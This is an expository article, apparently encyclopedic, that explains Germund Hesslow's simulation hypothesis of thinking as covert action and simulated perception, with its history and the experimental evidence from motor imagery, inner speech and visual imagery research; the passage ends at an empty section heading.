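# The simulation hypothesis: thinking as covert action and simulated perception

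## Where the idea comes from and what it claims

The simulation hypothesis, proposed by Germund Hesslow, a neurophysiologist at Lund University in Sweden, holds that thinking is interaction with the environment that goes on inside the brain. For example, a traveller might sit with her eyes closed and work out how to walk from the railway station to a friend's flat. She imagines setting off and seeing the square in front of the station. She turns left at the far corner, sees a long flight of steps, thinks of her suitcase, and goes back to try the other street. Her legs have not moved and her eyes have been closed, but on Hesslow's account her brain has done much of what it does on a real walk. It has prepared movements without making them and produced something like the sights those movements would have brought, and each sight has prompted the next movement.

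Hesslow set this out in 2002 as three assumptions about the brain:

1. The motor system can prepare an action while the brain suppresses its execution. The result is a covert action.
2. The sensory areas of the brain can become active from within, in much the same way as when a person sees, hears or feels something. The result is a simulated perception.
3. A prepared action can call up the perception that it would normally cause, because the brain has learned that the one follows the other. Hesslow's word for this link is anticipation.

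Together they allow a simulation chain, in which a covert action calls up a simulated perception, the perception prompts another covert action, and so on. Hesslow uses "inner world" to mean the experience that accompanies such a chain and does not depend directly on anything outside.

In the abstract of *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, Hesslow (2012) equates thinking with simulated interaction, without qualification, but the introduction limits the claim to "some very important kinds of thinking". The hypothesis suits route-finding well, because an imagined walk can resemble a real one. Legal argument and arithmetic are harder cases, though Hesslow can reply that covert actions may be quite abstract, and that speaking is an action, so talking silently to oneself also counts as simulation.

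People usually regard thinking as limited to humans, or at most to the higher primates, yet nobody has found a brain structure that specialises in it. Hesslow points out that the brain's basic design is much the same in all mammals, and that the parts that have grown larger in humans do not seem to contain any radically new type of circuit. He therefore tried to explain thinking in terms of perceiving and moving, which all mammals can do.

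### Forerunners

Hesslow credits the parts of the hypothesis to the British philosophers who explained the mind by the association of ideas, beginning with David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which include sensations, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions. On this view, imagining a tree is a weak version of the experience of seeing one. Hume also held that when one thing has regularly come before another, the mind comes to expect the second when it meets the first.

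Alexander Bain, professor of logic at Aberdeen, came much closer. *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function*, a set of lecture slides (Hesslow, 2012), quotes three passages from the 1868 edition of Bain's *The Senses and the Intellect*, each of which anticipates one of the three assumptions. On action, Bain noticed that the idea of doing something tends to produce the action, and concluded that the idea must already be the action in a weaker form. In his words, "Thinking is restrained speaking or acting." Hesslow compares this to a radio that is on with the volume turned down, and to a car engine that runs with the clutch disengaged. On perception, Bain wrote that a revived feeling occupies "the very same parts, and in the same manner, as the original feeling". On anticipation, he thought that hardly any association matures sooner than the one between our own actions and their perceptible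 effects, such as striking a blow and getting a noise and a fracture.

Bain had few ways to test these ideas. In 1890 William James described the view that imagination is a milder degree of perception as the commonly accepted one, but Hesslow observes that its supporters had no real empirical evidence for it.

The twentieth-century behaviourists kept Bain's idea about action and dropped most of the rest. They wanted a psychology of observable behaviour, but a person can think while doing nothing that anyone else can see. John B. Watson's solution was that thinking is behaviour too small to notice. Otis (1920), a critic, quoted Watson's textbook as holding that thought "is the action of language mechanisms", by which Watson meant muscles. Otis was amazed that a psychologist would do without perception, ideas, attention and will. Watson was already moving away from the narrow formula. In *Is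 Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, Watson (1920) opened with a section headed as a correction, asked for a broader use of the word "thinking", and protested that behaviourists had never really held the view that critics attributed to them.

B. F. Skinner took a broader view in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), where he treated thought as behaviour that may be verbal or non-verbal, and covert or overt. By then there was evidence against the version that tied thinking to muscle movements, because a volunteer paralysed with the drug curare had reported thinking normally throughout. Hesslow keeps the behaviourists' claim that thinking is covert behaviour, but he places that behaviour in the brain and does not require any muscle movement. He also restores simulated perceptions, which Watson's theory left out.

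*Human Consciousness*, a 2018 review, gives another possible history of the idea. It places Hesslow in a line that starts with the British associationists and continues through the psychologist Edward Tolman, who described thinking as "covert trials", and Karl Popper's philosophy of conjectures and refutations. The line also includes David Ingvar, who had nearly formulated the idea of consciousness as anticipatory simulation about forty years before the review, though with brain-imaging data that now look doubtful. So the general idea that people try things out in their heads before doing them can't be credited to any one person. Hesslow's contribution was to specify which parts of the brain do this and to explain the process by association alone.

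### Hesslow's route to the hypothesis

Hesslow worked in philosophy before studying the brain. In *Causality and Determinism* (Hesslow, 1981), written while he was in Lund's philosophy department, he argued that scientists use the concept of a cause in a way that presupposes determinism. The paper continued a dispute he had started in 1976 by criticising Patrick Suppes's attempt to define causes by their effect on probabilities.

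In an interview on the Convergent Science Network podcast, Hesslow recalled that he began studying psychology in a mainly Freudian department and wanted something more scientific. He found a group in Lund that was tracing nerve pathways up the spinal cord to the cerebellum, a part of the back of the brain that helps control posture, balance and movement. He found the subject extremely boring but joined because the work was so good. Luckily for him, one form of Pavlovian conditioning, the learning by association that had interested him all along, turned out to take place in the cerebellum.

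Conditioning of this kind became his main research. An animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye, and after enough repetitions it blinks at the tone alone. Lund University's *New learning mechanism for individual nerve cells* describes how precise the learning is. If the puff has always come a quarter of a second after the tone, the animal blinks after a quarter of a second, and if the gap was half a second it waits that long. Hesslow, Fredrik Johansson and Dan-Anders Jirenhed traced this timing to single cells in the cerebellum. (Jirenhed also worked with Hesslow on the robots that tested the simulation hypothesis.)

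According to Hesslow on the podcast, an animal can still be conditioned to blink after experimenters remove most of its brain, including all the parts that support cognition and consciousness, and it needs roughly the usual amount of training. Associations can therefore form without thinking. This matters for a theory that explains thinking by associations, because the explanation would be circular if forming associations required thought. The experiments do not show that associations are enough to produce thought, and the circuit for blinking is not the one that would link an imagined step to an imagined view.

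Hesslow developed the hypothesis over three papers. In the first, in 1994, he asked whether neuroscience will explain consciousness. In a six-page article in 2002, he stated the hypothesis's three assumptions and collected evidence for each. In a 2012 review, he updated the evidence and extended the hypothesis to memory. On this extended view, a person recalls the Eiffel Tower by covertly going to Paris, and a monkey remembers where the experimenter hid its food because it keeps preparing to reach for it. Hesslow never worked on the hypothesis full-time. *Germund Hesslow*, Lund University's list of his publications, includes the review alongside papers on the cells of the cerebellum and a chapter in French on whether we need a concept of disease.

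### The parts of the brain involved

Sensory cortex is the part of the brain's outer layer that receives signals from the sense organs, with separate regions for sight, hearing and touch. From there, signals travel to the frontal lobes, which generate actions in response. Within the frontal lobes, signals flow mainly from front to back. They start in prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead, pass through premotor cortex, and end in primary motor cortex, whose cells send commands to single muscles or small groups of muscles.

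Commands become more specific as they pass from the front of the frontal lobes back to primary motor cortex. Hesslow's usual example is drawing a triangle. An area far forward in the frontal lobes produces the general command to draw the figure. Areas further back break this down into commands to fetch a pen and draw a horizontal line, and primary motor cortex makes particular arm muscles contract. The cerebellum and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help shape and time the movement.

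A covert action is a flow of signals that starts at the front of the frontal lobes, as in an ordinary action, and reaches the premotor areas but stops before it can move a limb. Hesslow calls it a suppressed or unfinished action. A simulated perception is activity in sensory cortex that is triggered by other parts of the brain rather than by the eyes or ears. Anticipation requires signals to travel from the frontal lobes back to sensory cortex, the reverse of the usual direction, and extensive nerve fibres run that way.

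Because the commands at the front of the brain are general, an imagined action doesn't have to specify every muscle movement. Hesslow writes that he can imagine going to Paris in a single step and immediately picture the Eiffel Tower.

The hypothesis holds that the brain simulates walking and seeing with the same areas that handle real walking and seeing, without a dedicated simulation system. Hesslow regards this as essential to his position. It separates him from researchers who assign simulation to its own system, though he mentions Rick Grush's 2004 emulation theory as a similar idea. It also fits his dislike of explanations that rely on inner maps and stored representations. In his lecture slides, he calls them homunculus theories in a new guise. A homunculus is a little man in the head who would have to read the map, and his own thinking would then need explaining.

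### Two theories with similar names

In the review of 2012 Hesslow writes "simulation theory" where he had earlier written "simulation hypothesis", and each phrase has a better-known owner.

In the philosophy of mind, simulation theory is an account of how people understand one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) dates its modern form to two 1986 papers, by Robert Gordon and Jane Heal. On this account, a chess player predicts her opponent's next move by imagining herself in the opponent's place, making a decision based on the opponent's beliefs and goals, and attributing that decision to the opponent. The rival view is that people predict each other using an unspoken psychological theory. Hesslow's subject is different, since his traveller doesn't have to work out what anyone else is thinking. He thinks the mechanism he describes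 is probably also at work when people understand others, but one could consistently accept his account of route-finding and reject Gordon's and Heal's account of chess.

Still, the uses of the word "simulation" are related. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a multidisciplinary glossary from 2024, defines simulation as running a process in advance, or again, outside the setting that normally triggers it. That definition covers both the traveller and the chess player. Philosophers who write about understanding other minds have debated whether a simulated state must resemble the original or must come from reusing the same mechanism. Hesslow is committed to both, since he holds that the activity in sensory cortex must resemble that of real perception and occur in the same tissue.

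The other idea called the simulation hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in 2003, is that the universe, including us, is a computer simulation. It concerns what the world consists of and has no bearing on how brains think.

### Two further questions

Even if Hesslow is right about human brains, it remains to ask what else his hypothesis applies to and how much it explains.

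Some AI systems plan by giving a possible action to a learned model of their surroundings, which predicts the result and then makes further predictions from it. This is much like a simulation chain, but Hesslow's hypothesis requires that the machinery for acting and perceiving does the simulating, and a planner may keep its model separate from both. Whether such a system implements the hypothesis therefore depends on how it works in detail.

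It is unclear whether Hesslow has a theory of consciousness. In *The inner world of a simple robot*, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) said that an inner world can be regarded as a critical feature of consciousness, and argued that there is a prima facie case that a particular robot has one in the same sense as humans. Five years later Hesslow claimed to have plausible answers to only "a couple" of the problems of consciousness, and said that many of the others were beyond the present reach of neuroscience. The hypothesis offers a reason why the traveller seems to see a flight of steps when her eyes are closed, but it is much less clear that it explains why seeing steps, real or imagined, should feel like anything.

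## Covert action: preparing a movement without making it

Before someone picks up a cup, her brain selects the movement, works out its parts and prepares the commands. In a covert action, her brain does all this but she doesn't move. Hesslow says the signals stop before they activate primary motor cortex, but some of the evidence he cites shows covert activity there too, so his definition is slightly too strict about where they stop. The hypothesis requires only that the brain prepares the movement without the body making it.

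A covert action is an event in the brain that takes a certain amount of time and, on Hesslow's account, calls up the sight of what would come next. It differs from an intention, which can last for months. A traveller who intends to visit Paris in the spring still intends to go while she is asleep. A covert action also differs from a plan in words. If the traveller silently tells herself to turn left at the corner, her covert action is speaking, and her brain need not prepare a step. A twitch too small to see is an overt action, because the command has reached the muscle.

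Covert actions don't have to be deliberate. Hesslow's lecture slides show a person who sees a red ball and at once gets ready to kick it, catch it, point to it and name it. The person carries out one of these responses, and the others remain unfinished. Experimenters can't easily study the unfinished responses, so most of the evidence comes from people who deliberately imagine moving.

### Thinking while paralysed

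John B. Watson's behaviourist theory held that thought takes place in the muscles, chiefly those of speech. In 1946 an anaesthetist named Scott Smith tested this incidentally, while investigating whether the paralysing drug curare makes people unconscious. Some doctors believed it did and were operating on patients with curare and no sedative. Smith doubted it and offered himself as a subject.

According to The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, a podcast episode about the experiment, Smith's colleagues started the drug at 2.11 in the afternoon. By 2.20 he could no longer speak, though he could nod and twitch his fingers. By 2.26 he could not breathe unaided or open his eyelids, but he was still signalling correct answers to questions. He went on losing movement until 2.45, when his colleagues put a breathing tube down his throat. Thirty years later he remembered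 feeling that he was drowning and would give anything for one deep breath.

Once Smith could not move at all, he could not signal either, so the evidence for those minutes is what he said afterwards. His report is enough to count against the idea that thinking consists of movements of the tongue and larynx. If it did, his thinking should have faded as those muscles went slack, but he remembered panicking.

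Curare blocks the junction between nerve and muscle, so it stops commands from moving the muscles but doesn't stop the cortex from issuing them. Smith's brain could therefore still prepare words and movements throughout. The results, published in 1947, refute Watson's theory. They are consistent with Hesslow's but don't support it, since anyone who believes that thought has nothing to do with movement would predict the same outcome.

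People can also imagine moving while their muscles are at rest, without any drug. In *Shared neural representation between motor execution and kinesthetic imagery*, Imai, Shinozaki and colleagues (2026) recorded the electrical activity of forearm muscles in ten men who tapped one finger, imagined tapping it, or did nothing. On the right side, their measure of muscle activity averaged 7.8 during tapping, 3.2 during imagined tapping and 3.0 at rest. The difference between imagining and resting was not statistically significant.

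### Timing an imagined walk

In *The timing of mentally represented actions* (1989), Decety, Jeannerod and Prablanc chose participants with good visual imagery and showed them a target 5, 10 or 15 metres away. The participants then either walked to it without looking or imagined doing so. They took almost exactly the same time in both conditions.

The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn has an explanation that doesn't involve the motor system. People know roughly how long a walk takes, and when someone asks them to imagine one, they wait about that long before reporting that they have arrived. In a second experiment in the same paper, participants carried 25 kilograms on their shoulders. Their real walks took no longer than before, but their imagined walks took about 30 per cent longer, so they can't have been reproducing the true durations. They may have been reproducing a mistaken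 belief that the load would slow them down, so a modified version of Pylyshyn's objection is still possible. The result is also a problem for the view that an imagined walk is simply a real one without the leg movements, because the two durations should then have changed together.

Hesslow himself says that such experiments are open to many interpretations and at best suggestive. O'Shea and Moran (2017), in *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?*, add that imagined and real times often don't match for complicated movements and two-handed tasks, and that experts' imagined times are closer to their real times than novices' are. They find the bodily evidence more convincing. When people imagine running on a treadmill, their heart and breathing rates rise with the imagined speed, and people have little voluntary control over either.

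### Evidence from the brain

In *Distribution of cerebral blood flow in the dominant hemisphere during motor ideation* (1977), David Ingvar and L. Philipson measured blood flow in the left hemisphere of six patients, four of them neurologically normal. The patients rested, imagined clenching the right hand rhythmically, and then actually clenched it. According to Hesslow, both imagined and real clenching raised activity towards the front of the frontal lobes, but only real clenching activated primary motor cortex. This pattern fits his definition, though the study tested very few people and used a coarse instrument.

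Later imaging studies disagreed about whether imagery activates motor cortex. Hesslow's slides cite a 1996 study by Roth, Decety and colleagues in which motor cortex activity during imagery reached about 30 per cent of its level during real movement. But Imai and colleagues cite a count in which only 18 per cent of 122 imagery studies detected any motor cortex activation.

An experiment by Imai and colleagues suggests one reason for the disagreement. The average signal in the hand area of primary motor cortex did not rise significantly when the men imagined tapping. The researchers then looked at the pattern of activity across the area. They trained a program to recognise which of four fingers a man was tapping and tested it on scans of imagined tapping, and also did the reverse. The program picked the right finger 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With 14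 new participants and a different scanner, it was right 37.5 per cent of the time. The pattern in this area therefore seems to carry a little information about which finger is involved, in both real and imagined tapping. But when the researchers trained and tested the program on imagined tapping alone, it did not do significantly better than chance.

Another method is to stimulate the brain and see how readily it responds. Fadiga and colleagues (1999) applied magnetic pulses to people's motor cortex while they imagined bending and straightening the right forearm. Such pulses make muscles contract briefly, and the researchers recorded the response of the biceps, the muscle that bends the arm. According to Hesslow, imagining a movement lowered the threshold for exciting the cells that would carry its command out of the cortex. He concludes that imagery weakly activates even the final output.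 But the premotor areas also send fibres down to the spinal cord, so the extra excitability may come from them.

Hesslow's most striking evidence comes from CW, a patient with damage to both parietal lobes, whom Schwoebel, Boronat and Branch Coslett (2002) studied in *The man who executed "imagined" movements*. When they asked CW to imagine moving his hand, he moved it without knowing it. They suggest that imagining a movement normally involves holding it back, and that CW had lost the ability to do so. Hesslow agrees, and infers that an imagined movement is an ordinary movement that the brain suppresses.

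CW's left hand moved more accurately when he was imagining a movement than when he was trying to make it, but his right hand showed no such advantage. If an imagined action were exactly a deliberate action plus suppression, removing the suppression should have produced the same inaccurate movement that his left hand made deliberately. Schwoebel and colleagues propose that deliberate movement also relies on comparing predicted with actual sensations to keep track of the hand, and that this comparison had broken down in CW. If they are right, imagining a movement omits more than the final command to the muscles.

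### How the brain holds a movement back

Primary motor cortex helps prepare movements as well as execute them, so it is hard to say where the signals for a covert action stop. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, a 2023 modelling study using recordings from a macaque, starts from the finding that this area prepares and executes movements in approximately orthogonal subspaces.

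Suppose a muscle pulls in proportion to one cell's firing rate minus another's. If only the first cell speeds up, the muscle pulls harder. If both speed up by the same amount, activity in the cortex increases but the muscle's pull stays the same. More generally, let *x* be the list of firing rates and *W* the strengths with which the cells drive the muscles, so that the total drive is *Wx*. Any change in *x* that leaves *Wx* the same has no effect on the body. Researchers call such activity output-null.

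Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory*, summarise recordings from electrodes in human motor cortex during real and imagined wrist movements. Some of the activity was common to both, some occurred only in real movements, and some only in imagined ones. The activity specific to imagery kept the dynamical structure of a real movement but was output-null, meaning that it did not drive the muscles.

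This supports Hesslow's hypothesis, because the motor cortex produces activity organised like the movement while the hand stays still. But the activity during imagery was not a fainter copy of the activity during movement, which counts against the comparison with a radio turned down low and against Alexander Bain's view that the idea of an action is the action in a weaker form. If the cells can work in combinations that do not drive the muscles, the brain may not need a separate mechanism to block the movement, although CW's case suggests that whatever normally prevents it can fail.

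### How alike are imagining and doing?

O'Shea and Moran criticize motor simulation theory, which the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod developed from the 1990s on. Jeannerod held that covert actions are actions in every respect except that the person does not execute them. His theory is mainly about imagining, intending and watching movements, while Hesslow's is about thinking in general. But Hesslow's first assumption is close to Jeannerod's claim and relies on much of the same evidence.

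O'Shea and Moran accept that imagined and real movements share brain regions, but argue that the networks are not identical. The supplementary motor area, which helps to organise complex movements, is more active towards its front during imagery and further back during movement. Parts of prefrontal cortex are typically more active during imagery. They also complain that Jeannerod did not specify how simulation selects the elements of an action, checks progress towards the goal and prevents the movement. *Imagining the way forward*, a 2022 review of theories of motor imagery, repeats the complaint about missing mechanisms.

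One gap concerns how an imagined action ends. A real reach ends when the hand touches the cup, but in an imagined reach the hand never touches it. Hesslow can say that the simulated touch ends the reach and prompts the next action, but this only explains how a single step ends. He also says that a chain of such steps can in principle continue indefinitely unless an outside stimulus stops it. O'Shea and Moran discuss his association-based version separately from Jeannerod's and think that it too leaves the ending unexplained. The objection seems fair, since people stop imagining walks without anyone interrupting them.

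Van Caenegem and colleagues have since measured the overlap. They combined 697 papers on brain activity, of which 134 concerned imagined movement, 71 real movement and 492 working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. They used the coordinates of active spots reported in each paper to find where the spots clustered more than expected by chance. Sixty per cent of the network for imagined movement also belonged to the network for working memory, and only 28 per cent to the network for real movement.

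Those percentages exaggerate the difference. The working-memory network was about two and a half times as large as the one for real movement, so anything was more likely to overlap with it. When Van Caenegem and colleagues trimmed the networks to the same size, the figures became 36 and 32 per cent. The locations of the overlaps differed more clearly. Imagery shared more with real movement in several areas involved in touch and movement, and more with working memory towards the front of the brain. In dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the upper side of the frontal lobes, working memory recruited 92 per cent of the tissue that imagery recruited, and real movement recruited none of it.

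Hesslow has a reply to this. In his account of the monkey and its hidden food, working memory is itself a sustained covert action, so imagery should overlap with it. But then overlap with movement and overlap with memory would both confirm the hypothesis, and it becomes hard to say what scan result would count against it.

Two experiments that Van Caenegem and colleagues describe are harder for the simulation hypothesis to explain. When people did mental arithmetic at the same time, their imagined movements took longer but their real ones did not. Disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation had the same effect. Imagining a movement therefore draws on something that making it does not, perhaps because the person has to keep track of an action without sensations from the limb. If silent calculation is also covert action in the motor system, one might have expected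 it to interfere with real movements too, unless it uses a different part of that system, such as the part for speech.

### Does the preparation do the thinking?

Even if imagining a movement activated all the same motor areas as making it, that activity could be a side effect of processes elsewhere in the brain, much as thinking about lemons makes the mouth water. To rule this out, researchers have to show that the motor activity contributes to the imagining.

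*Imagery of movements immediately following performance allows learning of motor skills*, a 2018 experiment, tested whether imagining a movement can help people learn in the way that preparing one does. People can learn to move a hand to a target against a force that pushes it off course. If the force switches between opposite directions, they normally fail to learn either correction, because each undoes the other. They succeed if they follow the reach with a second movement that differs for each direction of the force, and earlier work had shown that planning the second movement and then aborting it is enough. The 2018 participants only imagined the second movement, knowing they would not make it, and they still learned. Imagining a movement had the same effect here on how the brain controls the arm as preparing one, which would be strange if imagery were purely visual or verbal.

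The experiment shows that imagining a movement involves motor activity, but not that this activity produces the thought. O'Shea and Moran report that injury or magnetic interference in the lower parietal lobe can reduce or destroy the ability to form accurate images of movement, but that region lies outside the frontal areas where Hesslow locates covert actions. Stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex slowed mental calculation as well as imagery, so it may have disturbed a general ability to concentrate. On this evidence, people who imagine a movement prepare it to some extent. It is less certain that this preparation lets them think about the movement, and the evidence is weaker still for thoughts that aren't about movement.

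### Going to Paris in one step

Hesslow needs covert action to cover thoughts that don't rehearse each movement, so he extends it to abstract actions, such as an imagined trip to Paris in a single step. This makes the hypothesis far more plausible as an account of everyday thought, but it may also make the hypothesis trivial. If any prefrontal activity that brings an image to mind counts as an action, then "going to Paris" may be no more than a thought of Paris. The imagined sight of the Eiffel Tower would then follow by the ordinary association of ideas, an explanation Hume could have given without mentioning the motor system.

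A covert command can still meaningfully be called an "action" if it could start the behaviour once nothing held it back. The command to go to Paris passes this test, at least in principle, because in the right circumstances it leads to buying a ticket and walking to a train. The thought that Paris is the capital of France does not pass, since it would not make a person do anything in particular. Hesslow does not state the test in this form, but it follows from his description of a simulated action as suppressed or unfinished.

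CW's hand carried out movements he was only imagining, which supports the hypothesis for hand movements. But nobody has described a patient who starts a complex action, such as a trip to Paris, when asked only to imagine it. The motor imagery experiments that Hesslow relies on use simple, specific actions such as clenching a fist, bending an arm or walking a short distance, while the breadth of the hypothesis depends on actions as general as going to Paris. A fair test would compare frontal activity in people who actually set out to do something complicated with frontal activity in people who only imagine doing it in a single step.

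### Talking to oneself

Inner speech is a better candidate because speaking is plainly an action. Speakers also hear their own voices nearly every time they speak, so they have had a lifetime to learn what each word sounds like. Most people say that silent speech seems rather like hearing a voice.

Hesslow's explanation starts with an ordinary conversation. A question reaches auditory cortex and then Wernicke's area, which is involved in understanding speech. This prompts Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, to form a reply, and motor cortex moves the mouth. A person talking to himself aloud hears his own remark and answers it by the same route. If preparing a remark can activate the auditory areas directly, he can leave out the movement and the sound and carry on the conversation silently. He doesn't have to compose each remark consciously beforehand, since people often reply before they are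 aware of what they are going to say.

An early measurement went against this. In *Activation of the supplementary motor area during voluntary movement in man* (1979), counting aloud markedly increased blood flow in the supplementary motor area, but silent counting activated no particular area of cortex. Taken at face value, this result is as much a problem for every other theory of silent counting as it is for Hesslow's. The counting must have happened somewhere in the brain, so the method probably missed it.

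In a better experiment, Thomas Whitford and colleagues (2017) asked people to produce a speech sound silently at a precise moment, and played a sound through headphones at the same instant. The brain normally responds less to a person's own voice than to other sounds, apparently because it can predict that voice. Its electrical response to the played sound was smaller when the silent and played sounds matched, but not when they differed. Silent speech thus carries a prediction of a specific sound, much as Hesslow's hypothesis requires. However, the participants may have imagined hearing the sound without preparing to say it, in which case the result would be weak evidence about action.

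Some people report little or no inner speech, which Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) call anendophasia. They compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhyme, so their reports seem to reflect a real difference. The two groups did equally well at switching between tasks, although psychologists had thought that people silently prompt themselves with words to do this.

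People who report having no inner voice clearly think, so not all thinking can be silent speech. Hesslow never claimed that it was. He can suggest that these people rely on other covert actions, or that they prepare words in the usual way but hear them too faintly to notice. Their difficulty with rhymes fits the second suggestion, because judging a rhyme depends on the sound of a word. But if covert speech can go unheard, their reports no longer count against the hypothesis, and only measurements of the speech areas could do so. The first suggestion is harder to defend for people who also have aphantasia, the inability to form visual images, because imagining a walk would give them no view to prompt the next step.

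## Simulated perception: seeing without a stimulus

On Hesslow's account, a simulated perception, such as the flight of steps that the traveller sees with her eyes closed, must resemble the activity of real perception. It must also be able to act as a stimulus, so that the brain responds to it much as it would to the real thing. The resemblance matters because the traveller's brain has already learned how to respond to real steps. If imagined steps produce similar activity, they can prompt the same responses, such as the thought of her suitcase, without further learning.

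### Seeing without mental pictures

Parts of the brain can produce activity in the visual cortex like the activity that the eyes normally cause. The traveller then seems to see steps although there are none. Hesslow compares this to watching television. A viewer sees people on the screen because the set produces a pattern of light like the one that real people would produce, but there are no people inside the set, physical or mental. We might naturally say that the traveller is looking at a picture in her head, but Hesslow thinks this creates a needless mystery, since nobody can say what such a picture would be made of.

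The comparison has a weakness, because a television needs a viewer, and a viewer inside the brain would be the homunculus that Hesslow wants to avoid. He has to say that no one watches the activity in visual cortex, and that "looking" consists only of this activity causing further activity in the frontal lobes.

He avoids the words "representation" and "internal model" for a related reason. He accepts that learned connections could be called a model if they happen to give the right outputs. But he thinks the word sounds more explanatory than it is, like "dormitive virtue" as an explanation of why a drug makes people sleepy.

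### Turning shapes and remembering a square

Some of the best-known evidence about imagery predates brain scanning. In *Mental rotation of three-dimensional objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed people pairs of drawings of lopsided objects made of cubes and measured how long they took to recognise that both drawings showed the same shape. In some pairs, one object was the mirror image of the other. The recognition time increased linearly with the angle between the two objects, as if people were turning one of them in imagination until it matched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was a difficulty for the view that the mind works like a digital computer. A program that compared two lists of facts about cubes would not obviously take longer when the angle was larger.

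People were no quicker when the object had been turned flat on the page than when it had been turned in depth. If they were rotating a mental copy of the drawing, we would expect flat turns to be quicker, because only turns in depth change the drawing's outline. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) cites earlier researchers who concluded that people rotate something more schematic, with little visual detail. So the experiment suggests that people imagine the turn, but it is weaker evidence that they do so visually.

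Another kind of evidence comes from brain-damaged patients with unilateral neglect, who fail to notice things on one side and may ignore the food on the left half of a plate. Bisiach and Luzzatti (1978), in *Unilateral neglect of representational space*, asked two patients with left-sided neglect to describe familiar places from memory. Psychiatric Times' *Mental representations and unilateral neglect* identifies them as I.G. and N.V., who both knew the Piazza del Duomo in Milan, a square with a cathedral at one end. They first imagined looking at the cathedral from across the square, and then imagined the opposite view. Each time they left out most of what would have been on their left. They could describe the same buildings when they imagined them on their right, so they clearly remembered the whole square but could not call up the left side of the imagined view.

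Neglect is mainly a disorder of attention, however, and the same mechanism could direct attention to both real and imagined space even if visual cortex played no part. Patients can also neglect real scenes without neglecting imagined ones. Bartolomeo, D'Erme and Gainotti (1994), in *The relationship between visuospatial and representational neglect*, found that this was the most common pattern after damage to the right side of the brain, although every patient who neglected one side of imagined scenes also neglected real ones.

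An experiment by Ronald Finke (1979) bears most directly on whether imagined perceptions can act as stimuli. People who point at a target while wearing prisms that shift their view sideways miss at first, but with practice their nervous system corrects their aim. Hesslow reports that Finke's participants adapted even when they only imagined the pointing errors, and takes this as a sign that an imagined error can send the cerebellum the same kind of signal as a real one. A more familiar example of an imagined perception acting as a stimulus is the anxiety people feel when they think about a traumatic experience, though the cause could be the thought of what happened rather than an image of it.

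### Pylyshyn's objection and the evidence from the brain

Zenon Pylyshyn's explanation of the timing of imagined walks also covers much of this evidence. People have a lot of tacit knowledge about how things look and move, which they use without being able to state it. They know that a large turn takes longer than a small one. When they imagine turning an object, they may use that knowledge to work out what would happen and how long it would take, without using the visual system. On this view, the information behind a mental image could be stored in a form more like a description than a picture.

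The objection works well for mental rotation but less well for the patients in Milan. To use tacit knowledge to leave out the buildings on their neglected side, they would have had to know what a person with neglect fails to see, and people with neglect often don't realise they are missing anything. To explain Finke's experiment, Pylyshyn would have to suppose that the participants knew which way their aim should shift and adjusted it accordingly.

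Brain recordings provide a more general reply, since people who know how seeing works still don't know how to activate their visual cortex. Hesslow cites a 1977 experiment by Richard Davidson and Gary Schwartz. Imagining flashes of light raised electrical activity in visual cortex, and imagining a touch on the arm raised it in the area that receives touch signals from the arm. In 1993 two teams studied primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Denis Le Bihan's team used magnetic resonance imaging, and Stephen Kosslyn's used positron emission tomography, which tracks a radioactive substance in the blood. Both found that the area became active when people recalled or imagined something visual. Primary visual cortex is laid out like a map, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the view, so these results encouraged researchers such as Kosslyn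 who thought mental images were like pictures.

The activity also depends on what people imagine. Alumit Ishai and colleagues (2000) found that seeing faces, houses and chairs produces slightly different patterns of activity, and that the differences recur when people imagine them. The tutorial *Multivariate cross-classification* describes a stricter test by Mark Stokes and colleagues, who trained a program to identify from brain activity whether a person was looking at an X or an O. The program could then identify which letter a person was imagining.

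These experiments show where activity occurs and that it varies with the thing imagined, but Pylyshyn can still answer that a description of a face could in principle be stored in visual cortex too. *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery*, a 2026 review, accepts that some of the activity may reflect what an object means or what a person remembers about it, especially if the task does not demand a detailed image. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, also point out that a scanner cannot pick out single cells, so imagining and seeing might use different cells in the same region.

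Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded from single cells in the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. Their volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could monitor their seizures. The researchers described each object by 50 numbers, which they obtained by passing its picture through an artificial neural network for recognising images. If *x* is this list of numbers and *a* is a list of weights describing what a particular cell responds to, the cell fires more as *a·x* increases. For example, one cell might fire more the rounder an object is, whatever the object. Their paper, *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, reports that about 80 per cent of the visually responsive cells followed a rule of this kind.

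The patients then imagined some of the objects they had seen. About 40 per cent of the cells that had followed the rule responded to each imagined object much as they had when the patients saw it. According to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026), the responses were strong enough for the researchers to reconstruct the imagined objects. Fleming and Dijkstra point out that a visual description of the objects explained the activity better than a description of their meaning, and that 40 per cent is probably an underestimate because the measurements were noisy.

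This is the best evidence so far that imagining resembles seeing, and it makes Pylyshyn's position much harder to defend for objects of this kind. It doesn't show that there are pictures in the head, since a cell that responds to a weighted sum of features is not like a dot on a screen. But Hesslow's argument depends only on the resemblance. Wadia concludes that people have a generative model in their heads, a kind of description Hesslow avoids. The patients were recalling particular objects they had seen during the experiment, whereas the traveller may have to imagine a street she has never walked down.

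### Where imagining and seeing part company

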